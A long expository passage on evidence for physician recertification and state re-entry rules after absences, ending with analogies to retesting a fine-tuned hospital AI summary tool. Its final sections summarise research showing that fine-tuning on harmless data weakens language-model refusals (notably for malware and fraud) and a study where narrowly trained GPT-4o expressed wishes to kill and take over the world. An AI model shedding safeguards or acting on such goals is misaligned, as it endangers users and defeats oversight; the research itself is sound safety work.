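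According to I.M. Matters' *ABIM study finds MOC status associated with higher HEDIS process measures* (2018), an editorial on the study observed that scores around 50 percent would earn an "F" and called the differences between the groups unimpressive. The criticism of low scores applies to American outpatient care generally. Whether the differences are unimpressive is partly a matter of judgment, since a gap of 4.6 points means one more mammogram for every 22 eligible women.

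Internists who certified in 1991 appear in both of Gray's studies. In one, his team compared them with colleagues whom a rule had exempted from recertification and found no difference in preventable admissions. In the other, it compared those who had kept their certificates with those who hadn't and found differences on nearly every measure. Selection would produce this pattern, but the studies used different outcomes, so this doesn't prove that selection explains the second result.

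The most direct evidence that MOC can change care comes from its quality improvement component, which ABIM no longer requires. The American Board of Medical Specialties describes a trial that gave some physicians an MOC module on improving their own practice, some a Medicare payment incentive, and some both. Care for diabetes and high blood pressure improved in all three groups, and the module had an effect of its own. Pediatricians who earned MOC credit through joint hospital projects saw fewer deaths after heart surgery and fewer bloodstream infections in intensive care. We can't tell how many of those projects would have gone ahead without the credit.

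No comparable evidence exists yet for the longitudinal assessment. The case for it rests on laboratory and classroom research in which people remember more when tested repeatedly. According to the boards' own review, nearly all research on recertification predates the current program. A new natural experiment would also be hard to find because physicians now choose between the quarterly questions and the long examination, so any difference between the two groups could again reflect which doctors chose each option.

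### What examination scores predict

The evidence that scores predict patients' outcomes is considerably stronger. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, who care for patients during hospital stays, and 455,120 Medicare hospitalizations. The researchers ranked the doctors by their scores on ABIM's initial examination. Patients of doctors in the top quarter were 8.0 percent less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. The overall seven-day death rate was 3.5 percent, so this is roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 hospitalizations. Readmissions within seven days were 9.3 percent lower. At 30 days, the difference in deaths had shrunk to 3.5 percent and readmissions no longer differed.

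The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital, so the result does not simply reflect better hospitals hiring higher scorers. They also found that supervisors' ratings of these doctors at the end of training predicted none of the outcomes. But in another cohort study, *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, supervisors' ratings of professionalism and communication did predict how patients later rated the doctor. Each kind of assessment seems to predict the outcomes closest to what it measures.

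That work concerns the first examination a doctor takes. For the longitudinal assessment, ABIM (2025) reported on more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 hospitalizations. Doctors who scored in the top quarter had a seven-day death rate 8 percent lower than those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 hospitalizations, and a readmission rate 5 percent lower. But the hospitalizations took place in the two years before the doctors began the assessment, so the scores reflect existing differences between doctors, and the results cannot show whether answering the questions had any effect.

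Outpatient doctors with higher scores tend to use fewer services that rarely help anyone. ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 general internists and nearly 900,000 Medicare patients. Of patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter, 28.6 percent received at least one of 25 such services, compared with 31 percent in the bottom quarter. Much of the gap came from two tests, a thyroid hormone test for people with an underactive thyroid and prostate cancer screening in men 75 or older. ABIM estimates that 80,000 fewer Medicare patients a year would receive these services if every general internist used them at the top scorers' rate. The lead author, Jonathan Vandergrift, left open whether raising the other doctors' scores would make them practice like the top scorers.

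The American Board of Medical Specialties reviewed further studies of ABIM's recertification examination. In these studies, high scorers prescribed fewer drugs that are risky for older people and moved away from opioids for new back pain sooner after guidelines changed. In visits where the risk of a wrong diagnosis was high, patients of the most knowledgeable doctors had a 35 percent lower risk of death. State boards also disciplined high scorers less often, and for less serious conduct.

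The finding on discipline also bears on the second claim. Knowing more about kidney disease does not obviously stop a doctor from mistreating patients or falsifying records. Examination scores probably also reflect broader traits, such as conscientiousness, that affect many parts of a doctor's work. If so, a doctor who crams may raise her score without acquiring the traits that made scores a good predictor.

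### How much weight the scores can bear

*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much a patient's survival depends on the individual doctor. The study covered 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania and their 1,744 physicians, all of whom had taken the national licensing examination. An increase of one standard deviation in a physician's score was associated with 6 percent lower odds that a patient would die in hospital. Differences between physicians accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in the likelihood of death, and differences between hospitals for about 12 percent. Board certification was not a significant predictor of death once the model included the scores and other factors.

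Earlier work had similar findings. Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, describe a study in which a model that included recertification scores explained 13 percent of the variation in the quality of diabetes care. They contrast such modest effects with what happened when the Joint Commission introduced standard hospital measures in 2002. The share of heart attack patients who received aspirin on admission rose from 78 to 93 percent within two years. Other pressures may have contributed to that rise, but research on certificates shows no effect nearly as large. The benefit of a well-equipped practice may also depend on the doctor's knowledge. *Physician Clinical Knowledge, Practice Infrastructure, and Quality of Care* (2019) reports that among 1,301 internists, better-equipped practices delivered better care only if the doctor had scored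 well.

Where a doctor practices also affects the score. In *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020) followed doctors who moved to a new region after training. A decade later, those who had moved to areas with the heaviest use of medical care scored about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than those who had moved to areas with the lightest, even after the researchers accounted for their original scores. Researchers who compare doctors across regions may therefore mistake the effects of where doctors work for differences in their knowledge.

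Of the 6,662 doctors in the same study who first took the examination in 2002 and passed, only 3,896 took the recertification examination 9 to 13 years later. Some of the others had presumably retired or kept up only a subspecialty certificate. Research on recertification scores leaves out all the doctors who did not take the second examination, and they may include some of those most in need of a check.

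Most of this research also comes from organizations that sell examinations. Gray is ABIM's principal health services researcher, and ABIM funded the 2018 study. Furman McDonald, who co-wrote the 2024 study, is now ABIM's president. Abulela's co-authors work at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which runs the licensing examination. These organizations hold the scores, so it is practical for them to do the research, and their involvement doesn't make the figures wrong. An ABIM researcher reported the finding that the requirement had not reduced preventable admissions. The organizations' interest in examinations is more likely to affect which questions they study and how they present the results to the public. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) begins "You can draw a straight line" from good scores to good outcomes. In the 2026 announcement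 on low-value services, Gray called physician expertise a possible "powerful lever" for reducing waste, which goes beyond what a comparison of scores can establish.

Counting favorable and unfavorable studies doesn't show whether recertification works either. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* (Peri and Eisenberg, 2025) cites an analysis of 33 studies of MOC, of which 16 were favorable, 14 found no association and three were unfavorable. The count probably comes from a 2002 review in its reference list, *Specialty board certification and clinical outcomes*, by Sharp and colleagues. That review is about certification rather than MOC, and it came out only two years after the boards adopted MOC. As late as 2013, Buscemi and colleagues could find no published study that compared doctors who had completed MOC with doctors who had not. The count of 33 is therefore almost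 certainly not a count of MOC studies, and neither side should use it as one. Even a correct count would give a study of 105 doctors the same weight as a study of 7,000.

A newer review covers 44 studies and more than one million physicians. According to ABIM, researchers from the University of Ottawa and the Medical Council of Canada found that doctors with better scores on licensing and certification examinations had fewer patient deaths, fewer complaints and lower malpractice payments. ABIM calls the review independent, and it was independent of ABIM, but the Medical Council runs its own licensing examination. The review adds to the evidence that scores predict performance, but doesn't address whether repeating the examination improves performance.

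The remaining evidence is physicians' own reports of learning, such as those in ABIM's *Survey finds many physicians report learning and changing patient care* (2025). *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning* (Gray, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also surveyed endocrinologists about their learning, and six of its seven authors work at ABIM. Relying on such answers is awkward for the boards, because their main argument for testing doctors is that people are poor judges of their own competence and that the least skilled are the worst judges. If doctors can't tell how much they know, they can't reliably tell how much they have learned.

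### What a failed test means

Even if a test predicts performance, a board still has to decide what to do about a doctor who fails, and that decision depends on how many doctors have really fallen behind. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 doctors have fallen behind, and the test fails 80 percent of those 50 and 10 percent of the rest. A real test may be better or worse.

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
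|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen behind | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Up to date | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 doctors who fail the test, only 40, or 30 percent, have fallen behind. The other 95 are competent but had a bad day or met questions far from their own practice. They outnumber the 40 because so many competent doctors take the test, even though a competent doctor seldom fails it.

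The test is still useful, because a doctor who fails it is about six times as likely to have fallen behind as a doctor picked at random. That justifies a closer look, but it is a poor reason to end a career. If the 135 took a second test of equal accuracy, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 42 would fail again, and 32 of them, or 77 percent, would actually have fallen behind. But the two rounds together would miss 18 of the original 50. A second written test would probably do less well than this, because an oncologist who fails on cancers she never treats will fail on them again. A review of her patients' records would be a better second check, since its errors would have different causes.

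The share of failed doctors who have fallen behind also drops as the problem gets rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 had fallen behind, the same test would fail 107 doctors, about 7 percent of them correctly.

In the original example, 86.5 percent pass, but we can learn very little about patients from that figure alone. The board could raise it to 99 percent by lowering the passing score, without changing how any doctor practices. We would expect a high pass rate if nearly all doctors are competent, but also if the test is too easy to find those who aren't. The 99 percent that ABIM reported for 2025 is even weaker evidence of benefit, since it mostly reflects participation.

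### Checking the retest itself

Anyone who retests a modified AI system needs the same two kinds of evidence. A hospital that scores each new version of its discharge-summary tool should keep the scores and compare them with what happens on the wards, such as how often a physician has to restore a missing allergy. Benchmark scores are not enough without this comparison. ABIM's researchers had thousands of doctors to study, but one hospital will see too few versions to learn much from their overall scores. It can learn more by checking individual predictions, such as whether a version that tested badly on kidney patients also makes more errors with them in practice. Hospitals that use the same product could pool their results.

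If a hospital uses only the versions of an AI system that pass, it can't learn how the failed versions would have performed, much as research on recertification loses track of doctors who drop out. The hospital can avoid this by running a failed version on real cases without showing its drafts to the staff who treat the patients. A medical board has no equivalent, because it can't let a doctor who failed treat patients just to study the results.

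The hospital can also measure the error rates that were made up for the screening example. It can plant known faults in copies of the system, such as an instruction to leave out allergies, and count how many the retest catches. It can also run the retest repeatedly on the approved version and count how often that version fails, which gives the false alarm rate. This rate matters most for frequent small updates, because few of them do any harm and so most failures will be false alarms.

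Whether the retest improves care is a separate question. A doctor may learn from taking a test, but a model with fixed weights does not, so retesting it helps patients only if someone blocks, restricts or repairs a version because of the result. A hospital group could measure the effect by introducing the retest at a randomly chosen half of its hospitals and comparing serious errors in the summaries that physicians sign at each half. ABIM never set up such a comparison, and the closest one came from an exemption it granted for other reasons.

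## Readmitting a physician after an absence

Routine renewal assumes that a physician has kept seeing patients. When a physician asks to return after years away, the state medical board has no recent work to judge and must find another way to tell whether she can practice safely.

Suppose an internist practiced for nine years, then left to look after her father and let her license lapse. Four years later, she wants to work in an outpatient clinic. The rules she would have to meet vary a good deal from state to state.

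### When an absence starts to count

The Kansas State Board of Healing Arts rule *Reentry active license; medicine and surgery and osteopathic medicine* lets the board require a re-entry agreement from anyone who has not practiced for two years. The Oregon Medical Board's *Re-Entry to Practice* lets the board ask for an examination after 12 months away and a re-entry plan after 24. The Maine Board of Licensure in Medicine's *Guidelines for Physicians and Physician Assistants Regarding Reentry to Practice* require a plan after two years, and a formal re-entry program for anyone who has been unlicensed and out of practice for more than five. Guidance that the Washington Medical Commission adopted in November 2025 only encourages physicians to complete a program after 24 months away.

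The differences used to be at least as wide. In 2013, 37 boards told the American Medical Association that an absence of a certain length triggered re-entry requirements. Thirteen of them set the threshold at two years, seven at five years and two at one year, according to the Tennessee Board of Medical Examiners' *Report on Physician Reentry*, from about 2016. The internist, with four years away, would not have reached the threshold in the seven states that set it at five years.

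Tennessee's report describes the legal effect of the trigger most clearly. More than two years away from clinical practice creates a presumption of incompetence, which the applicant may rebut. The internist therefore has to bring enough evidence to show that she is still competent, and the board does not have to show that she has forgotten anything. Until she has shown this, the board may interview her, require an examination or attach conditions to her license.

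The evidence the board will accept depends on how long she has been away. Between two and five years, passing a general examination may be enough, as may passing a specialty board's certification examination within the 12 months before she applies. Between five and ten years, the board considers a recent certification examination case by case. After ten years, it requires a formal assessment. At four years, the internist could probably rely on the general examination, though the board would first consider her training, her previous field and the work she intends to do.

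A rule triggered by absence from practice also has to define practice. Under Tennessee's report, any direct patient care in the previous two years counts, so a physician who volunteered for one afternoon at a free clinic could avoid the presumption by producing a patient's chart. This definition is easy to apply, but one afternoon is poor evidence that she has kept up her skills. Maine's board looks for at least 12 months of active practice under a license from another state or Canada.

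Boards miss some absences because the rules mostly take effect when a physician applies for a license. If the internist had kept renewing her license, her board might not have known that she had stopped practicing. In a survey by the Federation of State Medical Boards for its 2025 report, only 57 percent of responding boards said they ask licensees whether they are in active clinical practice. The Federation wants every board to ask at renewal.

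### What the board weighs

The Federation's report recommends that boards decide each case on its circumstances. A board should consider how long the physician practiced before she left, how long ago she finished training, and whether she kept up her certification until she left. It should also consider what she did while away, and count chart review, teaching, volunteering and courses in her favor. It should compare her previous work with the work she plans to do, including any procedures. The internist's nine years of experience and return to familiar office work are reassuring, but her four years without any clinical activity are a concern.

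The rules of Kansas, Maine and North Carolina include a factor that the Federation's list leaves out, which is how much the field has changed during the physician's absence. It deserves separate attention because long experience protects the internist only against forgetting what she once knew. She may still never have heard of drugs or guidelines that arrived after she left.

A returning physician who wanted to change specialties would need retraining, which may mean a new residency. The Federation gives the example of an obstetrician-gynecologist who wants to practice family medicine. One who wants to give up obstetrics and practice only gynecology would not necessarily need retraining, because she has already trained in gynecology. Oregon's board likewise does not accept re-entry as a way to switch specialties.

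When a physician has been absent because of illness, the board has to judge her health as well as her competence. The Federation recommends that boards rely on a state physician health program, which can confirm that she is fit to work and monitor her afterwards, and avoid demanding her medical details. Once she is found fit, she should face the same re-entry requirements as anyone else. In states without such a program, the board has to interpret sensitive records itself. The Federation warns that physicians who expect the board to read their records may withhold information from their own doctors, and suggests that boards replace specific diagnoses with general terms to reduce bias.

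Discipline can cause an unplanned absence. A board may suspend a physician until she meets certain conditions. If she has been out of practice for more than two years by the time she meets them, she may also have to go through re-entry, even if the original order never mentioned it. The Federation asks boards to warn of this possibility in the order, and it counts past discipline among the factors in any re-entry decision. The Federation's earlier *reentry to practice draft for comment* listed different requirements after discipline or a criminal conviction as a separate key consideration, but the final list does not include it. Kansas is stricter and refuses its re-entry license to anyone who stopped practicing because the board revoked her license or because she gave it up to avoid formal proceedings.

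### Finding out what she still knows

A written test is the cheapest way to gather evidence of a returning physician's competence. The Special Purpose Examination (SPEX) is a one-day test of general medical knowledge for physicians who have already been licensed. About 70 percent of those who take it pass, according to the Tennessee Board of Medical Examiners, but they include physicians in disciplinary cases, so the rate for returning physicians may differ. In Oregon and under the Alabama Administrative Code, someone who fails three times must complete a year of residency or fellowship before trying again.

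A knowledge test can't show how the internist questions a patient or whether another doctor could follow her notes. The Center for Personalized Education for Professionals (CPEP), a nonprofit in Denver, assesses those skills too. *Physicians Reentering Clinical Practice* (Grace, Korinek and colleagues, 2011) describes its method. Each returning physician had two or three 90-minute interviews with board-certified physicians from the same specialty, saw two or three simulated patients, completed a documentation exercise and took a screening test for cognitive problems. Some specialties added a written test. Two physician reviewers and CPEP's executive director then agreed on a rating from 1, for someone ready to practice independently, to 4, for someone who needed a residency.

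CPEP's *Enhanced Reentry to Clinical Practice Program* now includes an analysis of simulated patient charts for clinicians who have been away for ten years or more. Simulated charts are further from the actual work than real ones, but a physician who has seen no patients for a decade has no recent charts to review. The evaluation generally takes a day and happens by video.

Drexel University's program for anesthesiologists combines testing with several weeks of teaching. Green, Iqbal and colleagues (2019), in *Success and Challenge When Returning to Clinical Practice*, explain that participants spend eight hours a day in the operating room but only watch. Many have no license and so can't get malpractice insurance. They talk to real patients before surgery, write practice notes that stay out of the patients' records, and work through emergencies on robotic models. At the end, the program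 writes a detailed letter about what each participant accomplished, without endorsing the physician as competent.

That reservation matters because someone eventually has to judge whether the physician is fit to return. According to the Oregon Medical Board's *Re-Entry to Clinical Practice* (2011), re-entry in Oregon is complete only when a program or mentor has written a letter verifying that she is. An account of what she accomplished would not, on its face, meet that requirement.

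### The plan and the supervisor

After the assessment, the physician writes a re-entry plan. Under the Federation's template, she states when and why she stopped practicing, what the assessment found, and what she will do about any gaps. She also describes her intended patients, setting and procedures, names a supervisor, and gives start and end dates for supervised work. The board must approve the plan, and she must later prove that she completed it.

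The internist's plan might include courses on drugs introduced since she left and several weeks of seeing patients with an experienced internist at the clinic. It would not need to cover intensive care, which she does not intend to practice.

Boards use the word "mentor" loosely. The Federation defines a mentor as someone who gives advice and support and has no special duty to report to the board, while a supervisor observes the physician and tells the board whether she can work independently. Maine's guidelines call the supervisor a "practice mentor." Ideally, the supervisor has practiced in the same clinical area for the past five years without being disciplined and holds a specialty certificate.

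Tennessee's task force admitted that its board was not well equipped to judge who would make a good supervisor, and preferred that a specialist organization assess the physician first. The supervisor should have no relationship with her that could cloud his judgment. But she may pay him, which gives him some reason to please her or to supervise her for longer than necessary. The task force therefore wanted them to agree in writing beforehand on what happens if he finds her unready. A supervisor who falsely vouches for her may face discipline himself.

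### From close supervision to a full license

Maine's sample agreement sets out the stages in the most detail. The internist would first pass the examination or complete whatever other preparation the board required. She would then receive a conditional license, which would let her treat patients at one named location under one named supervisor.

The returning physician works under direct supervision for at least 240 hours of patient care, or six full-time weeks. The supervisor takes part in each patient's care as much as necessary to be personally responsible for it. This stage ends only when the physician has completed the hours and the supervisor has concluded that patients no longer need the protection.

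She then practices under general supervision for at least 12 more months. She sees patients herself, and the supervisor regularly reviews a representative sample of her cases afterwards and discusses them with her. During both stages, the supervisor sends the board monthly reports and must report within 48 hours any care that seriously threatened a patient's safety. If the supervisor leaves or her job ends, she must stop practicing immediately. The board can extend the second stage if it sees signs of a weakness, and in an extreme case it can end the attempt and have her surrender the license.

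When the board decides that she has completed the agreement, it may lift the conditions and issue a full license. Under Kansas's rule, however, she "shall be granted an active license" once she completes the plan. Until then, she may not work outside the plan's scope, and she can renew the temporary license only once without the board's approval. A full license restores only the state's permission, so any hospital where she wants to work must still decide on her privileges.

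### What happens to physicians who return

The Oregon Medical Board counted 66 physicians (about 13 a year) who returned to practice under agreements between January 2020 and December 2024, along with 35 physician associates, 45 acupuncturists and one podiatrist. The count leaves out those who applied and gave up, and it doesn't measure how the 66 physicians practiced afterwards.

Grace and colleagues provide the best-known figures on how ready returning physicians are, from a study of 62 physicians whom CPEP had assessed since 2003. All had left practice voluntarily, were under no discipline and wanted to return to their old field after an average of 8.1 years away. About a quarter were ready to practice independently, and most of the rest needed some structured education.

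| Years out of practice | Ready for independent practice (1) | Moderate needs (2) | Extensive needs (3) | Needed a residency (4) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 6–10 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2.18 |
| 11–15 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 16 or more | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.80 |

Average results worsen with time away, but individuals vary widely. Among the 19 physicians with the shortest absences, seven were ready at once and seven had extensive needs. A board that knew only how long each physician had been away could not have told the two groups apart. Whether a physician held an active license didn't help predict the result either.

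The trend is less certain than it looks. Older physicians also did worse, and age and time away were so closely linked in this group that the researchers could not separate their effects. CPEP also gave a third interview to ten of the 15 physicians who had been away for more than ten years, compared with four of the other 47, so it had more chances to find gaps in the first group. The study had no comparison group of physicians who had never stopped practicing, so we don't know how many of them would have earned a 1. CPEP also provides the kind of education its assessments recommend, which gives it an interest in finding that physicians need it.

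Of the 22 physicians who went on to CPEP's education program, 16 had completed it by the time of the study, and all 16 were in practice. Three more were still enrolled and three had withdrawn. At Drexel, nine of 12 anesthesiologists reached their goals, though two of the 12 had come straight from practice abroad and several wanted a residency place. These results mainly measure whether people got the license, job or training they wanted, and don't show whether patients were any safer.

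Evidence on the outcomes of re-entry programs is scarce. The American Medical Association's *Guidance on Physician Reentry* (November 2025) calls it "limited and dated". *Competence Assessment and Structured Educational Remediation* (2022) notes that few studies measure the quality of disciplined physicians' care after remediation. The Federation of State Medical Boards asks boards to track how many physicians complete re-entry, how long they stay in practice, and how many later attract complaints. Boards would first need to know how many professionals had left practice and applied to return, but 69 percent of those responding to the Federation's survey did not collect that data.

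### How fast skills fade, and why two years

The Federation acknowledges that the two-year cutoff is based on the experience of state boards and of people who assess physicians. Tennessee's board uses the cutoff but found little evidence that two years was the best choice.

Main and Anderson worked at the agency that regulates Australian health professions, which was reviewing its own rules. For *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* (2023), they searched for research published since 2015 and found 12 usable studies, none of high quality. The studies did not agree on when a returning practitioner should be assessed.

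A 2014 review for Britain's General Medical Council concluded that clinical skills decline over six to 18 months, steeply at first and then more gradually. Skills in managing an emergency airway or using a defibrillator weaken four to six months after training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts about a year. Experience makes a large difference. After the same training in keyhole surgery, novices were back at their starting level within six to 18 months, but experienced surgeons still performed well at 18 months.

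These findings suggest that a two-year trigger comes late for someone who performs risky procedures. The Covid pandemic halted routine cataract surgery in Britain for eight months, an absence too short to reach an American two-year trigger. In one survey, 29 percent of eye surgeons reported difficulties when they resumed, and less experienced surgeons reported them more often. Only one in nine had returned with a formal plan.

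We can infer much less about the internist from the same findings. Most of the studies tested people some months after a short course in a single skill, and many of those people were trainees who had never stopped working. Main and Anderson point out that nobody knows whether the results extend to less complex work, such as adjusting a patient's blood pressure drugs. Few studies examined long absences. Grace and colleagues did, but their group with the shortest absences included everyone who had been away for one to five years, so their results can't support a two-year cutoff over a one-year or four-year one.

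Other professions have not settled on a cutoff for absences either. The Texas Board of Nursing uses four years, based on a 1994 study that was never published. A panel of experts on military nursing agreed that nurses should go through a return program after 18 months away, and agreed even more strongly on two years, but this is again professional opinion.

Two years is therefore a convention. It is easier to defend as a cutoff when exceeding it leads to an individual assessment than when it leads automatically to a long program. If the cutoff is in the wrong place, a one-day examination is a small burden on the internist. A year of supervision is a much larger one and should be based on what the assessment found. Main and Anderson also see a case for letting returning practitioners start with simpler work and take on complex work after an on-the-job assessment. This would reduce the harm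 from a badly chosen cutoff, because the physician could do useful work in the meantime.

### Cost, scarce places and doctors who stay away

The examination cost $1,300 when Tennessee's board wrote its report, but a longer route can cost far more. CPEP's program for long absences takes most primary care physicians about six months from enrollment and most specialists about nine. Maine makes the applicant responsible for all costs. The Federation accepts that programs are expensive but argues that boards need the information they provide. It points physicians to state vocational rehabilitation agencies, which can often help with the cost. Washington's commission suggests that employers pay in return for later service, and CPEP's *Streamlined Reentry Program* is a pilot for family physicians that is intended to be more cost-effective. These measures may well help individuals, but physicians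 are still responsible for finding the money.

Places are also hard to find. An obstetrician whom MDedge interviewed moved from Rhode Island to Texas for a program after four years of caring for relatives. Drexel takes one returning anesthesiologist at a time. Video assessment has made the first step easier, but CPEP still expects physicians to find their own supervisor and clinic and can't guarantee that either exists nearby. The North Carolina Medical Board used to help design each program, but says it stopped because returning clinicians needed more attention and expertise than it could offer.

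A physician may need to treat patients under supervision to regain her license, but she can't treat patients without a license, and in many states she can't get malpractice insurance without one either. Conditional licenses like those in Kansas and Maine solve this problem. Not every state offers a license for training, and the Federation encourages boards to check whether their states do.

Inconsistent rules make planning difficult, especially for a physician who moves to another state during her absence. The Federation recommends consistency among states but lets each board adapt its guidelines, so large differences are likely to remain. Some variation is reasonable, because a neurosurgeon and a family doctor need different checks. It is harder to see why one state should require a supervised plan for an internist when another would only encourage the same internist to follow one.

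The most serious worry is that the requirements keep out doctors whom patients need. The American Medical Association says that about 10,000 physicians a year qualify to re-enter practice. That figure matches a rough calculation by Grace and colleagues, who applied the rate of return among Arizona physicians between 2003 and 2006, about 1.5 percent a year, to the whole country. Oregon has a little over 1 percent of the US population, so its share would be more than 100 physicians a year, compared with the 13 who return under agreements. The rules could account for some of the difference by deterring doctors. But the Arizona count may include short absences that Oregon's rules don't cover, and some physicians probably return without their board noticing.

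Some physicians who have stopped practicing might return. *A national survey of 'inactive' physicians in the United States of America* (Jewett, Brotherton and Ruch-Ross, 2011) covered physicians under 65 whom the American Medical Association listed as inactive. Of those who replied, 43 percent were neither working in medicine nor fully retired, and 19 percent had already returned. Only about a third replied, so the true proportions could be quite different.

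Surprise and stigma account for some of the deterrent effect, and boards could reduce both without lowering their standards. North Carolina's board says that clinicians are often "blindsided" by the requirements when they try to return, and the Federation wants boards to explain them before anyone leaves. A few hours of practice a week might have spared the internist most of the process. Oregon and Kansas state explicitly that their agreements are not disciplinary. Maine's agreement is a public record, and the board also reports it to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database best known for malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. A doctor who left to care for her father may reasonably object to being listed there.

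In a public health emergency, boards may relax the rules and let inactive physicians return under temporary waivers. The Federation says that those who want to stay on afterwards must complete re-entry. Comparing complaints about physicians who worked under these waivers with complaints about those who went through the full process would give some idea of what the process adds.

### Who has to prove what

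Re-entry combines a fixed threshold with requirements fitted to the physician. Because the threshold is fixed, everyone knows in advance when the burden of proof moves to the physician, and the board can ask questions without first finding a fault. The amount of proof it needs then depends on her history and intended work. If the board used only the threshold, the internist and a surgeon ten years out of the operating room would go through the same program. If it relied on case-by-case judgment alone, it would have to justify every inquiry afresh, and the most confident applicants might persuade it not to inquire.

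A hospital could apply the same combination to a modified AI system, but the threshold could not be a period of time, because a model with fixed weights does not change while it is out of use, although medical practice may. The hospital would instead have to state in advance which modifications shift the burden of proof to the maker. It could then ask for less evidence if the system has a long record and will return to the same work, and for more if the maker also wants it to take on new work.

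## Finding out what a modification changed

In the earlier example, a vendor fine-tunes a discharge-summary tool on a hospital's old summaries to match the house style. The hospital approved the original version because it rarely omitted an allergy from its drafts, left a gap when a chart gave no dose instead of inventing one, and could read patient records but not alter them. Before the hospital relies on that approval again, someone has to find out which of these facts are still true.

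The limit on altering records still holds, because the surrounding software enforces it and the vendor did not change that software. The model's track record on allergies is in doubt because the model learned what a summary should contain from the old summaries. If their writers were careless about allergies, it may have learned to make the same mistakes. Research since 2023 suggests that a reviewer should also recheck the habit of leaving gaps, even though it has nothing to do with house style.

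### Why a narrow change can spread

A developer fine-tunes a model on examples, each of which pairs an input with the answer the developer wants. The training program calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would make that answer more likely, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. If θ stands for the original weights, the program searches for the change Δ that minimizes

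−Σ log p(answer | input; θ + Δ),

where p is the probability that the changed model gives to the wanted answer, and the sum runs over all the training examples. No term in this formula concerns behavior that the examples leave out. If some of the weights that shape the style of a summary also help the model leave a gap for a missing dose, the program will move them with no regard for the gaps.

Researchers have studied this most closely for refusals of harmful requests. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the weight changes that would improve a task with those that would strengthen refusals, in three models of seven or eight billion weights. The changes for refusals lay along only a few directions, and the changes for tasks often pointed partly the opposite way. Long training on harmless code, for example, can therefore weaken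 refusals without anyone intending it.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, doubt that this conflict is the main cause. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on harmless examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with refusals. The model still answered 52.7 or 66.7 percent of harmful requests, depending on how the team measured conflict, compared with 76.2 percent after training on random harmless examples. Conflict seems to make the damage worse, but the damage can happen even when there is little conflict.

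Guo's team argues instead that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. To test this, they copied the final layer's activity from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one at the point where an answer begins. This restored 97 percent of the lost preference for refusing over complying. If they are right, fine-tuning can disable a safeguard while leaving most of the model's other abilities intact, so good performance on other tasks is weak evidence that the safeguard still works.

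### Harmless data and weaker refusals

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, both long superseded, on Alpaca, a general-purpose collection of instructions and answers. They sent each model 330 requests that its maker's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate was the share of answers with the worst grade.

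Later teams reused these requests with newer models and other automatic judges. The table gives results for harmless training data only.

| Team | Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Math problems | 1.5% | 14.5% |
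| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Database code | 1.5% | 45.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, with LoRA | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 2.4% |

The same model starts at 1.5 percent in one team's tests and 6.2 percent in another's, perhaps because the judges differed. Comparisons within a row are therefore more reliable than comparisons between teams.

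Zhang's results show that the subject of the training data matters, since training on code did about three times as much damage to this model as training on math. The training method matters even more. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. It prevented the damage entirely with 100 examples, but with 5,000 the rate of harmful answers rose to 44.8 percent. A vendor's assurance that it used a gentle method means little unless the vendor also discloses how much training it did.

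An average can also hide where a modification did the most damage. Qi's team sorted the requests into 11 categories and found that refusals weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for the rest. This happened in both models and with each harmless dataset.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also undo safety measures in image generators. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) took generators whose ability to produce nudity or violence had been suppressed with other researchers' methods, and fine-tuned them on harmless pictures. Many produced such images again, but the quality of their pictures stayed high, so someone who looked only at ordinary pictures would have noticed nothing wrong.

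These experiments show that a restraint can weaken unnoticed when the new training data include no cases that call for it. Leaving a gap where a dose is missing is a different restraint from refusing to help with fraud, but the new data call for neither. None of the experiments involved discharge summaries, and they don't show how often this weakening happens in a well-made clinical product.

### Misalignment after narrow training

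Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of code with security flaws. The model then expressed willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It differs from a weakened refusal because the user has not asked for anything harmful.

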